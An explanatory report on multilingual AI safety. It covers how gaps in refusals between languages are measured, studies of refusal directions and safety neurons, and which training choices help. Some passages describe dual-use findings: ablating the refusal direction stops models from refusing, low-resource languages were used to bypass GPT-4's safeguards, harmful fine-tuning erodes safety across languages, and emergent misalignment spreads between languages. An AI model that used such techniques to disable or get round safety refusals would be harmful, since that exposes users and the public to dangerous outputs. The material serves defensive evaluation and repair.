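The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, as in the formula for preference data. The first bracket describes the model, where θ_j is its general safety and δ_jL adjusts for how safe it is in this language. The second bracket describes how hard it is to answer safely, where β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ_L is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ_iL is any further difficulty of this prompt in this language. The multiplier α_i measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

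For a model with θ = 1 and a prompt with β = 0 and α = 2.7, close to the average α that Zhang and colleagues found, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2.7), or 94%. If Swahili adds 0.2 to the difficulty of every prompt and another 0.3 to this one (τ = 0.3), the chance falls to σ(1.35), or 79%. If the model is also unusually weak in Swahili, with δ = −0.2, it falls to 69%. A developer would check the prompt for a bad translation or a local meaning if τ were large, and add safety training in Swahili if δ were low.

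The answers alone can't determine all these numbers. If γ for Swahili went up by one and every τ in Swahili went down by one, the formula would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages as anchors, and held their τ close to zero. They also pulled the other values of τ towards zero unless the data strongly supported a larger one. This works if most prompts behave similarly across languages. In a simulation where half the prompts were harder outside English, all by the same amount, the method picked worse anchors than random selection.

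One study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. It ran each configuration ten times on 315 prompts in ten languages, which produced 1.9 million answers. The rate of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

Large values of τ were most common for theft, weapons and other physical harms, and less common for discrimination and self-harm. The largest was for a prompt about stealing a car, mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one up. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, and language and type of harm together explained 8%. A developer therefore can't use a list of weak languages and sensitive subjects to predict which prompts will fail, and has to test combinations of prompt and language.

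### Models that are least safe in English

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations gave their highest rate of unsafe answers in English. This contradicts the usual expectation that models are less safe in languages with fewer resources. The 22 were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. OpenAI's models followed the expected pattern more closely and were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

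Across the Grok configurations, the rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. To check whether the rate was lower in Bengali because Grok didn't understand the prompts, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for answers that showed incomprehension, such as a request to translate the prompt. It found them in 4% of Javanese answers and in less than 2% of those in Swahili, Bengali and English. Excluding these answers changed each language's rate by less than one percentage point.

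The check rules out the simplest form of the explanation, though it could still miss a model that understood a request but knew too little Bengali to give useful help. However, the researchers also read 300 answers by hand and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in the other languages, which suggests that the models really do behave differently. The pattern appeared again on XSafety, a separate dataset, where 22 of 53 configurations, including eight of OpenAI's, were least safe in English.

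Most of the 22 configurations share a model with another and differ only in their settings, so they provide less varied evidence than 22 separate models would. Six of the 16 distinct models were least safe in English. Most were also the smaller, cheaper models in a company's range, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Why studies disagree

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages and found that safety in English did not carry over reliably to the low-resource languages. This result and Zhang and colleagues' can both be correct, because the studies used different models, languages and measures.

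Safety test results vary widely between models. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that the open model Olmo failed on none of the English prompts from one dataset but on 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama failed most often in English. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 18 languages and reported multilingual safety scores from 46.0% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 77.5% for GPT-5.2. A study's findings therefore depend partly on which models it includes, and on how many versions of each.

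The lowest-resource languages in MultiJail are Bengali, which has well over 200 million speakers, and Swahili and Javanese, which have tens of millions each. Results can be far worse in languages with less text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the open model Qwen2.5-14B complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yorùbá, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. A model can comply without giving an answer that would be useful to a wrongdoer. The order of languages isn't always predictable. Among the Chinese minority languages in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice* (2026), models were safest on average in Uyghur and did worst in Mongolian on most measures.

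The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Zhang and colleagues compared total failure rates, whereas Migone counted failures only on prompts the model had answered safely in English. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 prompts unsafely in English and 12 in Bengali, including seven of the same prompts. On Zhang and colleagues' measure, its safety gap is minus eight percentage points, so it is safer in Bengali. On Migone's measure, its failure rate in Bengali is 6.3%, because it fails on five of the 80 prompts it answered safely in English. Migone's measure can't fall below zero, so it can't show that a model is safer outside English.

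Random variation also inflates this measure. A model that gave an unsafe answer to every prompt 10% of the time in both languages would score about 10% on a single run, even though it was equally safe in both. The measure is still useful to a developer worried about misuse, because it estimates what a person could gain by changing language after a refusal. The total failure rate is a better guide to how well a model protects Bengali speakers.

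Older results were far worse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that in 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach bypassed GPT-4's safeguards with 79% of harmful prompts in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. The 79% counts a prompt as successful if it bypassed the safeguards in any of several languages, so comparing it with a recent rate for a single language would exaggerate the improvement.

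### Harms that translated tests miss

A test translated from English covers the harms its English-speaking writers thought of. It won't include the toxic local products that a model recommended in Hausa, because those writers are unlikely to have heard of them. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from the studies they reviewed that translated English tests do not adequately represent harms rooted in a culture.

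Translated tests also include prompts about harms that mean little outside the original culture. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to review 30 prompts with excellent translations but unusually large values of τ. Twelve had a cultural mismatch, such as an American racial slur or a request for someone's US Social Security number. In five of the twelve, the translation kept the meaning, but the prompt came across differently, for example as less threatening. Thirty prompts are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

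People who live in a place are better at finding what is offensive or dangerous there. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a red-teaming challenge organised by Singapore's media regulator, in which more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries tested models in regional languages. They got the models to produce over 1,000 stereotypes. Model judges are a poor substitute for local people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study in which models graded text in 28 languages and had difficulty judging subtle harms such as microaggressions and bias.

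Tests in a single language also miss the way many people write. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that switching between languages within a conversation is normal in many African settings. A patient in Kano might describe symptoms in Hausa and name the medicine in English, and a test written only in Hausa or only in English would not include that message.

Prompts written locally have no English counterpart, so researchers can't use them to calculate a safety gap. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines translated, adapted and native prompts in a dataset of 45,000 entries in 12 languages. Zhang and colleagues object that only some of the prompts are native and that these lack matched versions in other languages. But a prompt about a remedy sold only in northern Nigeria has no sensible match in Korean. A developer can keep a translated set for comparing languages and a local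 set for finding local dangers, and report the results separately.

### Differences that a harmless rate does not show

Two harmless answers can still give a person very different advice. Anthropic looked for such differences in Claude's conversations in 20 languages, The Decoder reports. The company studied exchanges where the model had to weigh trade-offs or make a subjective judgement, and grouped hundreds of values that appeared in the answers into four scales, such as warmth against rigour. It adjusted for topic, task and the values that users expressed.

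Claude's answers were warmest in Hindi, then in Arabic, with more politeness, humour and affirmation. In English and Russian, Claude more often questioned assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Its Dutch answers were especially candid. Anthropic suggests that two people who asked about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get quite different impressions of it.

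The same difference could affect safety. If someone proposes replacing a prescribed medicine with a herbal one, an affirming answer may be more dangerous than a sceptical one, even if neither contains anything a safety test would count as harmful. Anthropic didn't test this. The four scales captured only about 15% of the variation left after its adjustments, so language is far from determining how Claude answers. The company checked its labelling by hand and on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but couldn't rule out some bias between languages. It also couldn't tell whether the differences were a sensible adaptation to local manners or an unintended result of training.

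### Which languages researchers study

Most published safety research is about English. In a 2025 review of nearly 300 publications, cited by Lemofouet and colleagues, Yong and colleagues found that the gap between English and other languages was growing. For their own review, Lemofouet and colleagues began with about 1,500 papers on safety in low-resource languages and related subjects, and found only 50 relevant enough to keep. They also found that African languages have fewer safety datasets than other regions' languages.

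The table lists some of the main multilingual datasets, as Zhang and colleagues, Lemofouet and colleagues and the developers of *HaloGuard 2.0* describe them.

| Dataset | Languages | Size | Origin of the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiJail | 10 | 3,150 prompts | Translated from English |
| XSafety | 10 | about 28,000 prompts | Translated, largely by machine |
| M-ALERT | 5, all European | 75,000 prompts | Translated from English |
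| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | 29,053 answers | Translations and real conversations |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 45,000 entries | Translated, adapted and native |

A test set with more prompts does not necessarily cover a wider range of languages. M-ALERT has more than 20 times as many prompts as MultiJail but covers only high-resource languages. MultiJail has only one language native to sub-Saharan Africa, Swahili. XSafety has none, and Ma and colleagues tested none among their 18 languages, which include Czech, Dutch and Swedish.

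Newer datasets have begun to fill the gap. Besides AfriGuard, which covers ten African languages, Azime and colleagues mention TukaBench, a 2026 test of refusals in African languages. It uses culturally grounded scenarios and includes harmless prompts. They also warn against relying on refusals alone, since a model can appear to refuse and still provide the harmful information. Even with these additions, the datasets cover a few dozen of the world's several thousand languages. For most languages, a developer would have to build the first safety test itself.

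## Why a refusal learned in one language works or fails in another

A safety test can show that a model answers more harmful requests in Swahili than in English, but not why. The model may not process Swahili well enough to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may tell them apart and still fail to refuse. The answers look the same in both cases, but one problem takes much more work to fix than the other. Researchers can distinguish the two cases in open-weight models because they can examine the numbers the model computes while producing an answer.

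### Activations, directions and scores

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers, and each of the model's layers in turn changes these lists. The list for one token after one layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that several research groups have studied, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. An activation is like a point with 4,096 coordinates, and a direction is like an arrow from one point towards another.

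To compute a refusal direction, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and average the activations of each set at the same layer and token:

r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts).

Dividing r by its own length gives an arrow v of length 1. Projecting a prompt onto the direction means measuring how far along the arrow its activation h lies, which gives a single score:

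s = h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If harmless English prompts average (1, 2) and harmful ones (5, 5), then r is (4, 3). Its length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). The average harmless prompt scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2, and the average harmful one scores 7. Suppose also that the model refuses any prompt that scores above 6, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. The table adds invented figures for two more languages.

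| | Harmless average | Score | Harmful average | Score | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 2) | 2 | (5, 5) | 7 | 84% |
| Swahili | (−3, 4) | 0 | (1, 7) | 5 | 16% |
| Twi | (0, 5) | 3 | (0.4, 5.3) | 3.5 | under 1% |

In Swahili, the harmful prompts lie as far from the harmless ones as in English, and in exactly the same direction. But every Swahili score is two points lower, so most harmful prompts fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 4 for Swahili would raise refusals of harmful prompts to 84% and hardly affect harmless ones. No threshold works for Twi, because a threshold of 2.5, low enough to catch 84% of the harmful prompts, would also block 69% of the harmless ones.

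In a real model, the threshold stands for a range of scores rather than an explicit cutoff. As the score rises through that range, the answer becomes more likely to begin with a refusal.

### A direction that many languages share

Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusals. When they removed it, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones.

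In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this work from English to 14 languages. They computed a direction for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless machine-translated prompts, and found that the directions were nearly parallel. Removing a direction computed in German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance with harmful requests to roughly 90% or more in the other languages, whatever their script. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B cut compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yorùbá.

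Languages can share a refusal direction because models process much of a text's meaning the same way in different languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models use highly similar internal features across languages and that language-specific features emerge in later layers. Models trained without any English developed the same kind of shared representation, so the sharing doesn't depend on English.

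If the direction is shared, something else must explain the gaps in refusal. Wang and colleagues attribute them to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when two groups form tight clusters far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But Yorùbá scored 0.32, higher than German, even though the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yorùbá and under 4% in German. The score doesn't fully explain the gaps because it measures how far apart the clusters are, not whether the harmful one reaches the threshold. In the invented example, Swahili would have the same score as English.

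Yorùbá was also the only one of the 14 languages with very few resources, so *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Only the Belarusian direction was close to parallel with the English one. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had almost no consistent effect on refusals, even in those two languages.

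The partial success in Bashkir and Tajik is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because adding a direction raises the score of every prompt, harmful or not. The result shows that the model can refuse in Tajik, but not that it can tell which requests to refuse.

### Harm recognised but not acted on

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested this second ability directly in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They used three open models and 23 languages, six of them low-resource: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yorùbá. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

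The researchers computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest low-resource results were far better than chance. In this limited sense, the models distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in languages where they seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, as in the Swahili example.

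A threshold taken from high-resource languages therefore often misclassified these prompts, particularly in Qwen and Llama. Resetting it with one or two harmful examples and an equal number of harmless ones in the prompts' own language often helped. Keeping the shared direction and moving the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from so few examples.

A model can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues therefore built a small classifier that reads the activations, and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts per language. They added the shared direction when the classifier flagged a prompt and removed it otherwise. The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages.

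| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused before | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% |
| Harmful prompts refused after | 62.7% | 90.8% | 48.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused before | 13.5% | 10.1% | 5.9% |
| Harmless prompts refused after | 20.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Remaining failures that the classifier had missed | 32% | 94% | 50% |

The last row shows that the paper's title is too sweeping. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were on harmful prompts that the classifier labeled harmless. Most of Qwen's were on prompts that the classifier correctly flagged but the model answered anyway. In Amharic, an extreme case, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32% after the researchers added the direction, up from 4%.

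The true refusal rates are probably a little lower than these. In a check of 600 answers, the model judge counted 32 as refusals that people did not, and missed 13 real ones. But the improvement doesn't depend on machine-translated prompts. On a test that native speakers wrote or edited in Indonesian and three regional languages of Indonesia, the method raised refusals from 6–16% to 60–89%, depending on the model.

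### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found far less transfer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts into four African languages, then rewrote them with local references and phrasing. The researchers computed the harmful-minus-harmless difference in each language and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

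retained share = (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English) × 100%.

In the invented example, Swahili retains 100% because its difference is (4, 3), the same as in English. Twi, with a difference of (0.4, 0.3), retains 10%.

The real shares were below 10% in 11 of 12 pairings of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. The share retained in Hausa ranged from −1.6% to 1.0% across models. A negative share means that harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones. Within each language, the differences for translated and localised prompts were almost parallel, so local phrasing wasn't the main problem.

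The researchers also estimated how likely each model was to begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase, in English or the local language. The average was about 1%. Hausa had the highest figure, 3.6%, although it retained almost none of the English direction. Swahili had 0.2%. The share of the English direction that a language retains is evidently a poor guide to which language gets more refusals. The estimate misses refusals that use other words.

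### Whether the accounts conflict

Aziz and colleagues disagree with Oppong and colleagues partly because they measured different things. The retained share depends on the size of the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts, while sorting depends on that gap relative to the scatter in the scores. In the Twi example the gap is half a point. If scores scattered with a standard deviation of 0.3, a harmful prompt would still outscore a harmless one 88% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 2 it would do so only 57% of the time. A language can therefore retain 10% of the direction and still have usable scores if the scatter is small enough.

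This can't explain the six negative shares. Three were for Amharic in Llama and for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5, yet Aziz and colleagues found scores well above chance for both languages in Llama and Qwen models of similar size. The methods differed in ways that could matter. Aziz and colleagues computed the direction from ten languages pooled together and chose the layer in each model where it had the most effect on refusals. Oppong and colleagues used only English, reported their main results from the same layer in every model, and took their prompts from a different dataset. Until someone runs both methods on the same prompts, the safest reading is that some layers contain a usable signal for Amharic and Swahili, but that it is easy to miss.

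A model may also fail to refuse a harmful request because it understands the language poorly. Native speakers who read the models' answers in the African study found repetition, replies in the wrong language and corrupted Amharic script. Amharic also needs many tokens, which may distort the activations before any safety mechanism acts. But poor comprehension can't explain every failure, since Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

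Other evidence suggests that the accounts describe different stages of the same process. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, in English and several Indian languages. The harm signal appeared in the middle layers, where the activations contained the least information about the prompt's language. It was about one and a half times as strong in English as in any of the Indian languages. The change that produced a refusal came later and was almost at right angles to the harm signal. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared 18 languages and found that in those with moderately few resources, harm usually registered without triggering a refusal, while in some of the least-resourced, such as Yorùbá and Zulu, it barely registered in the later layers.

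The same language can belong to different stages in different models. The harm signal for Yorùbá was usable in the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested, but close to chance in the later layers of the models tested in *Minionese*. A developer therefore has to measure the signal in its own model.

### Shared safety neurons

While directions describe a whole layer at once, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for the individual components behind refusals. They call these components neurons. Each is a single row or column in the tables of numbers that a model uses to pass information between tokens. They selected neurons that strongly affected the output on harmful prompts but not on ordinary ones, then identified which of these English shared with each other language. The shared safety neurons made up less than 0.3% of the total.

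The researchers switched these neurons off and measured the rate of unsafe answers in languages other than English, including Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Nepali. On one test, the rate rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in Qwen3-8B and from 34.3% to 40.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons hardly changed the rate. This is good evidence that refusals in these languages depend partly on components that the models also use for English.

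Much of the safety mechanism may be specific to each language, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe the shared neurons as the backbone of safety outside English. In their tests, switching off all the safety neurons for each language, shared or not, raised the rate by an average of 26 percentage points in Qwen and 37 in Llama, compared with nine and six for the shared neurons alone. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the averages cover somewhat different languages and the shared set is smaller. A follow-up, *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), traces connected pathways across layers and again finds that only a sparse subset is shared.

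Training a shared component in one language may not help in another. When the researchers trained the models on safety data from high-resource languages only, the average rate of unsafe answers on the same test fell from 30% to 7% for Llama but rose from 8% to 43% for Gemma.

### Misbehaviour that spreads between languages

Bad behaviour can also pass from one language to another. *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024) found that harmful training in one language weakened safety in all the others tested. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example misbehaves much more widely, can also spread between languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that small Tiny Aya models trained on harmful English text also misbehaved in Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yorùbá. The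 misbehaviour spread most to the languages whose activations overlapped most with a shared direction.

This fits the evidence on refusals, but the underlying effect may be fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment and found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Models also seemed to recover quickly with a little good training, but most of that recovery disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length.

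Even harmless training can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues trained six small models on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers in each of nine languages. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before. The same training in English hardly changed its behaviour in English. For Llama 3.2 3B, training in any of the nine languages increased compliance in English, but often not in the language of training. Hawkins and colleagues used stronger training settings than usual, though gentler ones also caused shifts. A clinic in Kano that adapts an open model with harmless Hausa medical texts could therefore weaken its refusals in Hausa, English or both, and would have to test both languages.

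### How far the results reach

Most of the models in these experiments have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and many date from 2024. The best commercial models are far more capable in low-resource languages, so poor comprehension probably explains less of their refusal failures, and a badly placed threshold relatively more. This is an inference from their ability, because outsiders can't read a closed model's activations.

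Some commercial models also show the reverse pattern. Grok, for example, gave unsafe answers less often in Bengali than in English. A shared direction could be consistent with this if Bengali prompts scored higher than English ones, but none of these experiments tested a model with that pattern. The separation between recognising harm and refusing appeared in several model families and in a mixture-of-experts design, so it is more likely to hold in large models than any particular percentage is.

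### What the cause means for spending

A developer can find out which problem it has before paying for much safety data. It needs a few hundred harmful and harmless prompts in the language and access to its own model's activations. The prompts are already labeled, so nobody has to grade answers to compute the scores. Checking the translations of 400 prompts would cost $160 at the 40 cents per item assumed earlier.

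If harmful prompts score clearly higher than harmless ones but the model seldom refuses, the shared mechanism probably works but has a badly placed threshold. The 64 prompts that Aziz and colleagues used would cost about $120 at the Hausa unit cost of $1.82. Confirming the repair with 270 graded answers, the sample size calculated earlier, would cost roughly $490. Both sums are small compared with the fixed cost of starting work in Hausa. Examples from one language may also work for others. A classifier calibrated on one low-resource language worked almost as well on the others in Gemma, but did much worse in Llama.

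If the scores are high enough but the model still answers, as Qwen often did in Amharic, moving the threshold won't be sufficient. The developer would need to train the model on refusals in that language.

If harmful and harmless prompts get nearly the same scores, buying safety labels first is a poor use of money. The model would have to learn more of the language, which requires pretraining text, and for a language such as Twi, enough text may not exist. A developer might pay for the text from its budget for making models more capable. Because a model can become less safe as it learns more of a language, the developer should repeat the inexpensive diagnostic test whenever it adds a lot of text.

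Recalibration is also better suited to preventing misuse than to protecting speakers from bad advice. On the Indonesian test, the classifiers had the most trouble with privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on a chatbot, and less trouble with direct requests for help with wrongdoing.

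## What training in one, several or machine-translated languages achieves

If moving a threshold isn't enough, the model needs more safety training, and the developer has to choose which languages to train in. Most experiments on this choice use direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preference data without a reward model.

### Direct preference optimisation

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. In safety training, x is usually a harmful request, y₊ a refusal and y₋ an answer that helps with the harm. The method also needs two copies of the model. Training changes one copy, π, and leaves the other, π_ref, as it was at the start. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

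L = −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x)]).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The first ratio measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. As in the reward model, the function σ turns a difference between two scores into a probability, but the scores now come from the language model's own probabilities. The constant β controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. The smaller β is, the more the probabilities have to change before the loss becomes small.

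Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, making the refusal 1,000 times as likely and the harmful answer a thousandth as likely reduces the loss to 0.22. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a 100-token refusal becomes 1,000 times as likely if each token becomes only about 7% more likely.

The formula has no term for language. A training pair in English changes the model's behaviour in Slovak only if the two languages share the parts of the model that training adjusts. The formula also has no separate penalty for over-refusal, so a model trained only on harmful prompts can reduce its loss by refusing everything.

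### Twelve European languages

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani compared several mixes of languages. They built RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages. Models wrote harmful prompts in each language, covering 14 categories of harm. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of it that no longer refused wrote the unsafe answers. The researchers kept a pair only if two safety classifiers agreed that the prompt was unsafe and the refusal safe, which left 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test prompts per language.

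An ordinary Llama model already refuses most harmful requests, which would have made the effect of new training hard to see. The researchers therefore started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B from which other people had removed the refusal direction. They trained these on four mixes of languages. The table shows the average rate of unsafe answers in a western group of languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish) and an eastern group (Czech, Latvian, Lithuanian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian).

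| Safety training | Pairs | 8B, western | 8B, eastern | 70B, western | 70B, eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Western languages only | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
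| Meta's original training | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is not enough, and the results for the 70B model support this. After training in English only, it gave unsafe answers to 19.8% of prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, more than with Meta's original training. After training in all 12 languages, the rates were 1.5% and 0.7%. The 8B model, however, did slightly better with English alone, giving unsafe answers to an average of 2.5% of prompts across the 12 languages, compared with 3.5% after training in all of them.

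This may be partly because the small model often stopped answering in the user's language. After training in English only, it replied in Slovak to just 23% of Slovak prompts. An English refusal still prevents misuse but does little for someone who can't read English. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the prompt.

The full mix also has 12 times as many pairs as the English one, so some of the 70B model's improvement could come from more data rather than more languages. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the amount of data constant and trained the 8B model on one language at a time. English gave the best average across all 12 languages. Latvian gave the worst average, 20.8%, and left the model answering 35% of English prompts unsafely. In seven of the 11 other languages, training in English produced fewer unsafe answers than training in the language itself, though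 many of the safe answers were probably in English. Safety carried over best between closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese or Polish and Czech.

Training hardly affected scores on Global MMLU, the multilingual exam benchmark. The 8B model averaged 52.4% before training and between 52.0% and 52.4% after it, and the 70B model fell from 73.0% to between 72.7% and 72.9%. No language's score fell by as much as one percentage point. But multiple-choice questions don't measure how well a model writes. On short writing tasks graded by a model judge, the 8B model became less fluent and less accurate after training, mostly in the eastern languages. The 70B model usually became more fluent but often less accurate.

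RefusEU contains only harmful prompts, so it can't measure whether models over-refuse, but there is some reason to expect that they do. A researcher read machine translations of 100 pairs per language and found that every preferred answer was a proper refusal, but the rejected answer was dangerous in only 57% of the German pairs, compared with 96% of the Polish ones. Training on a pair whose rejected answer is harmless teaches the model to refuse where a careful reply would have been fine.

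All 12 languages have a fair amount of text online, so English training probably left a smaller gap in Slovenian than it would in Hausa.

### Italian, and local harms

Adding a second language to safety training does not always help. For *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, Wu and Brandao (2026) trained small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to imitate safe answers, either in English only or in English and Italian. Before this training, most of the models were less safe in Italian than in English. English-only training sometimes failed to improve their Italian answers and made some models worse, while bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Adding safety instructions to the prompt worked more reliably.

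These models could already refuse, unlike those in the RefusEU experiment. Further training can disturb refusals a model has already learned, which might explain the uneven results. Wu and Brandao also used supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model good answers but no bad ones to avoid.

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere (2024) asked whether training should treat harms that people recognise everywhere separately from those that depend on local knowledge. They paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts, about 900 per language, and to label each as global or local. One local prompt, in Filipino, asked why the Badjao, an indigenous people of the Philippines, should not get an education. Local harms made up 19% of the Arabic prompts and 49% of the Filipino ones.

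The team used a model to rephrase 100 of the prompts in each language and had GPT-4 choose between pairs of answers. This produced 5,457 safety examples in six languages, which the team mixed with 30,000 general ones. Supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation cut harmful answers from an 8-billion-parameter model by 54.7%, compared with 56.6% for fine-tuning alone. GPT-4 preferred the model trained with both methods to the original on 71% of ordinary prompts, so the safety training did not make it less helpful.

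Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, which was 11.6 points more than training on global harms did. Global examples also reduced local harms, but by less. A developer that pays Hindi speakers to write about dangers in India may therefore also get better protection against general dangers. The experiment used one model, and GPT-4 both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the exact margin is less reliable than the direction of the result.

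### Translated pairs

The cheapest way to get preference data in a new language is to machine-translate English pairs, but the model is then trained on any translation errors. For example, MultiJail has a Bengali prompt about medicine that is a mistranslation of one about drugs. If a developer paired that prompt with a refusal, the model would learn to decline questions about medicine.

Filtering removes many such errors. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a method for Hindi in which a model translates the text but leaves code, formulas and web addresses unchanged. A second model grades each translation on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the researchers discard any that scores less than full marks. They then check that the translated answer still fits the translated prompt. According to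 Lemofouet and colleagues, 40,000 filtered samples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

The Hindi data was used to improve the model's answers in general, so the five-to-one ratio may not hold for safety. The filter also depends on a model that can recognise bad Hindi, and in Wolof it might approve bad translations or throw out good ones. It cannot improve a poor original either. *CM-Align* (2025) points out that some of the English answers developers use as references are of low quality. Its method first selects better English references, then uses consistency between languages to choose the pairs.

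### Templates with harmless twins

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes how researchers turned 2,500 English prompts into more than a million in 44 languages. A model turns each prompt into a sentence with blanks, translates the sentence, and fills the blanks with harmful, harmless or local terms. A harmful question in Swahili therefore has a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording, which gives the model being trained practice in telling them apart.

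The researchers trained several open models to imitate refusals and helpful answers, then applied direct preference optimisation to pairs of each model's own answers. In the table, the first two rows for each model are averages over many languages, and the third is the share of school mathematics problems solved.

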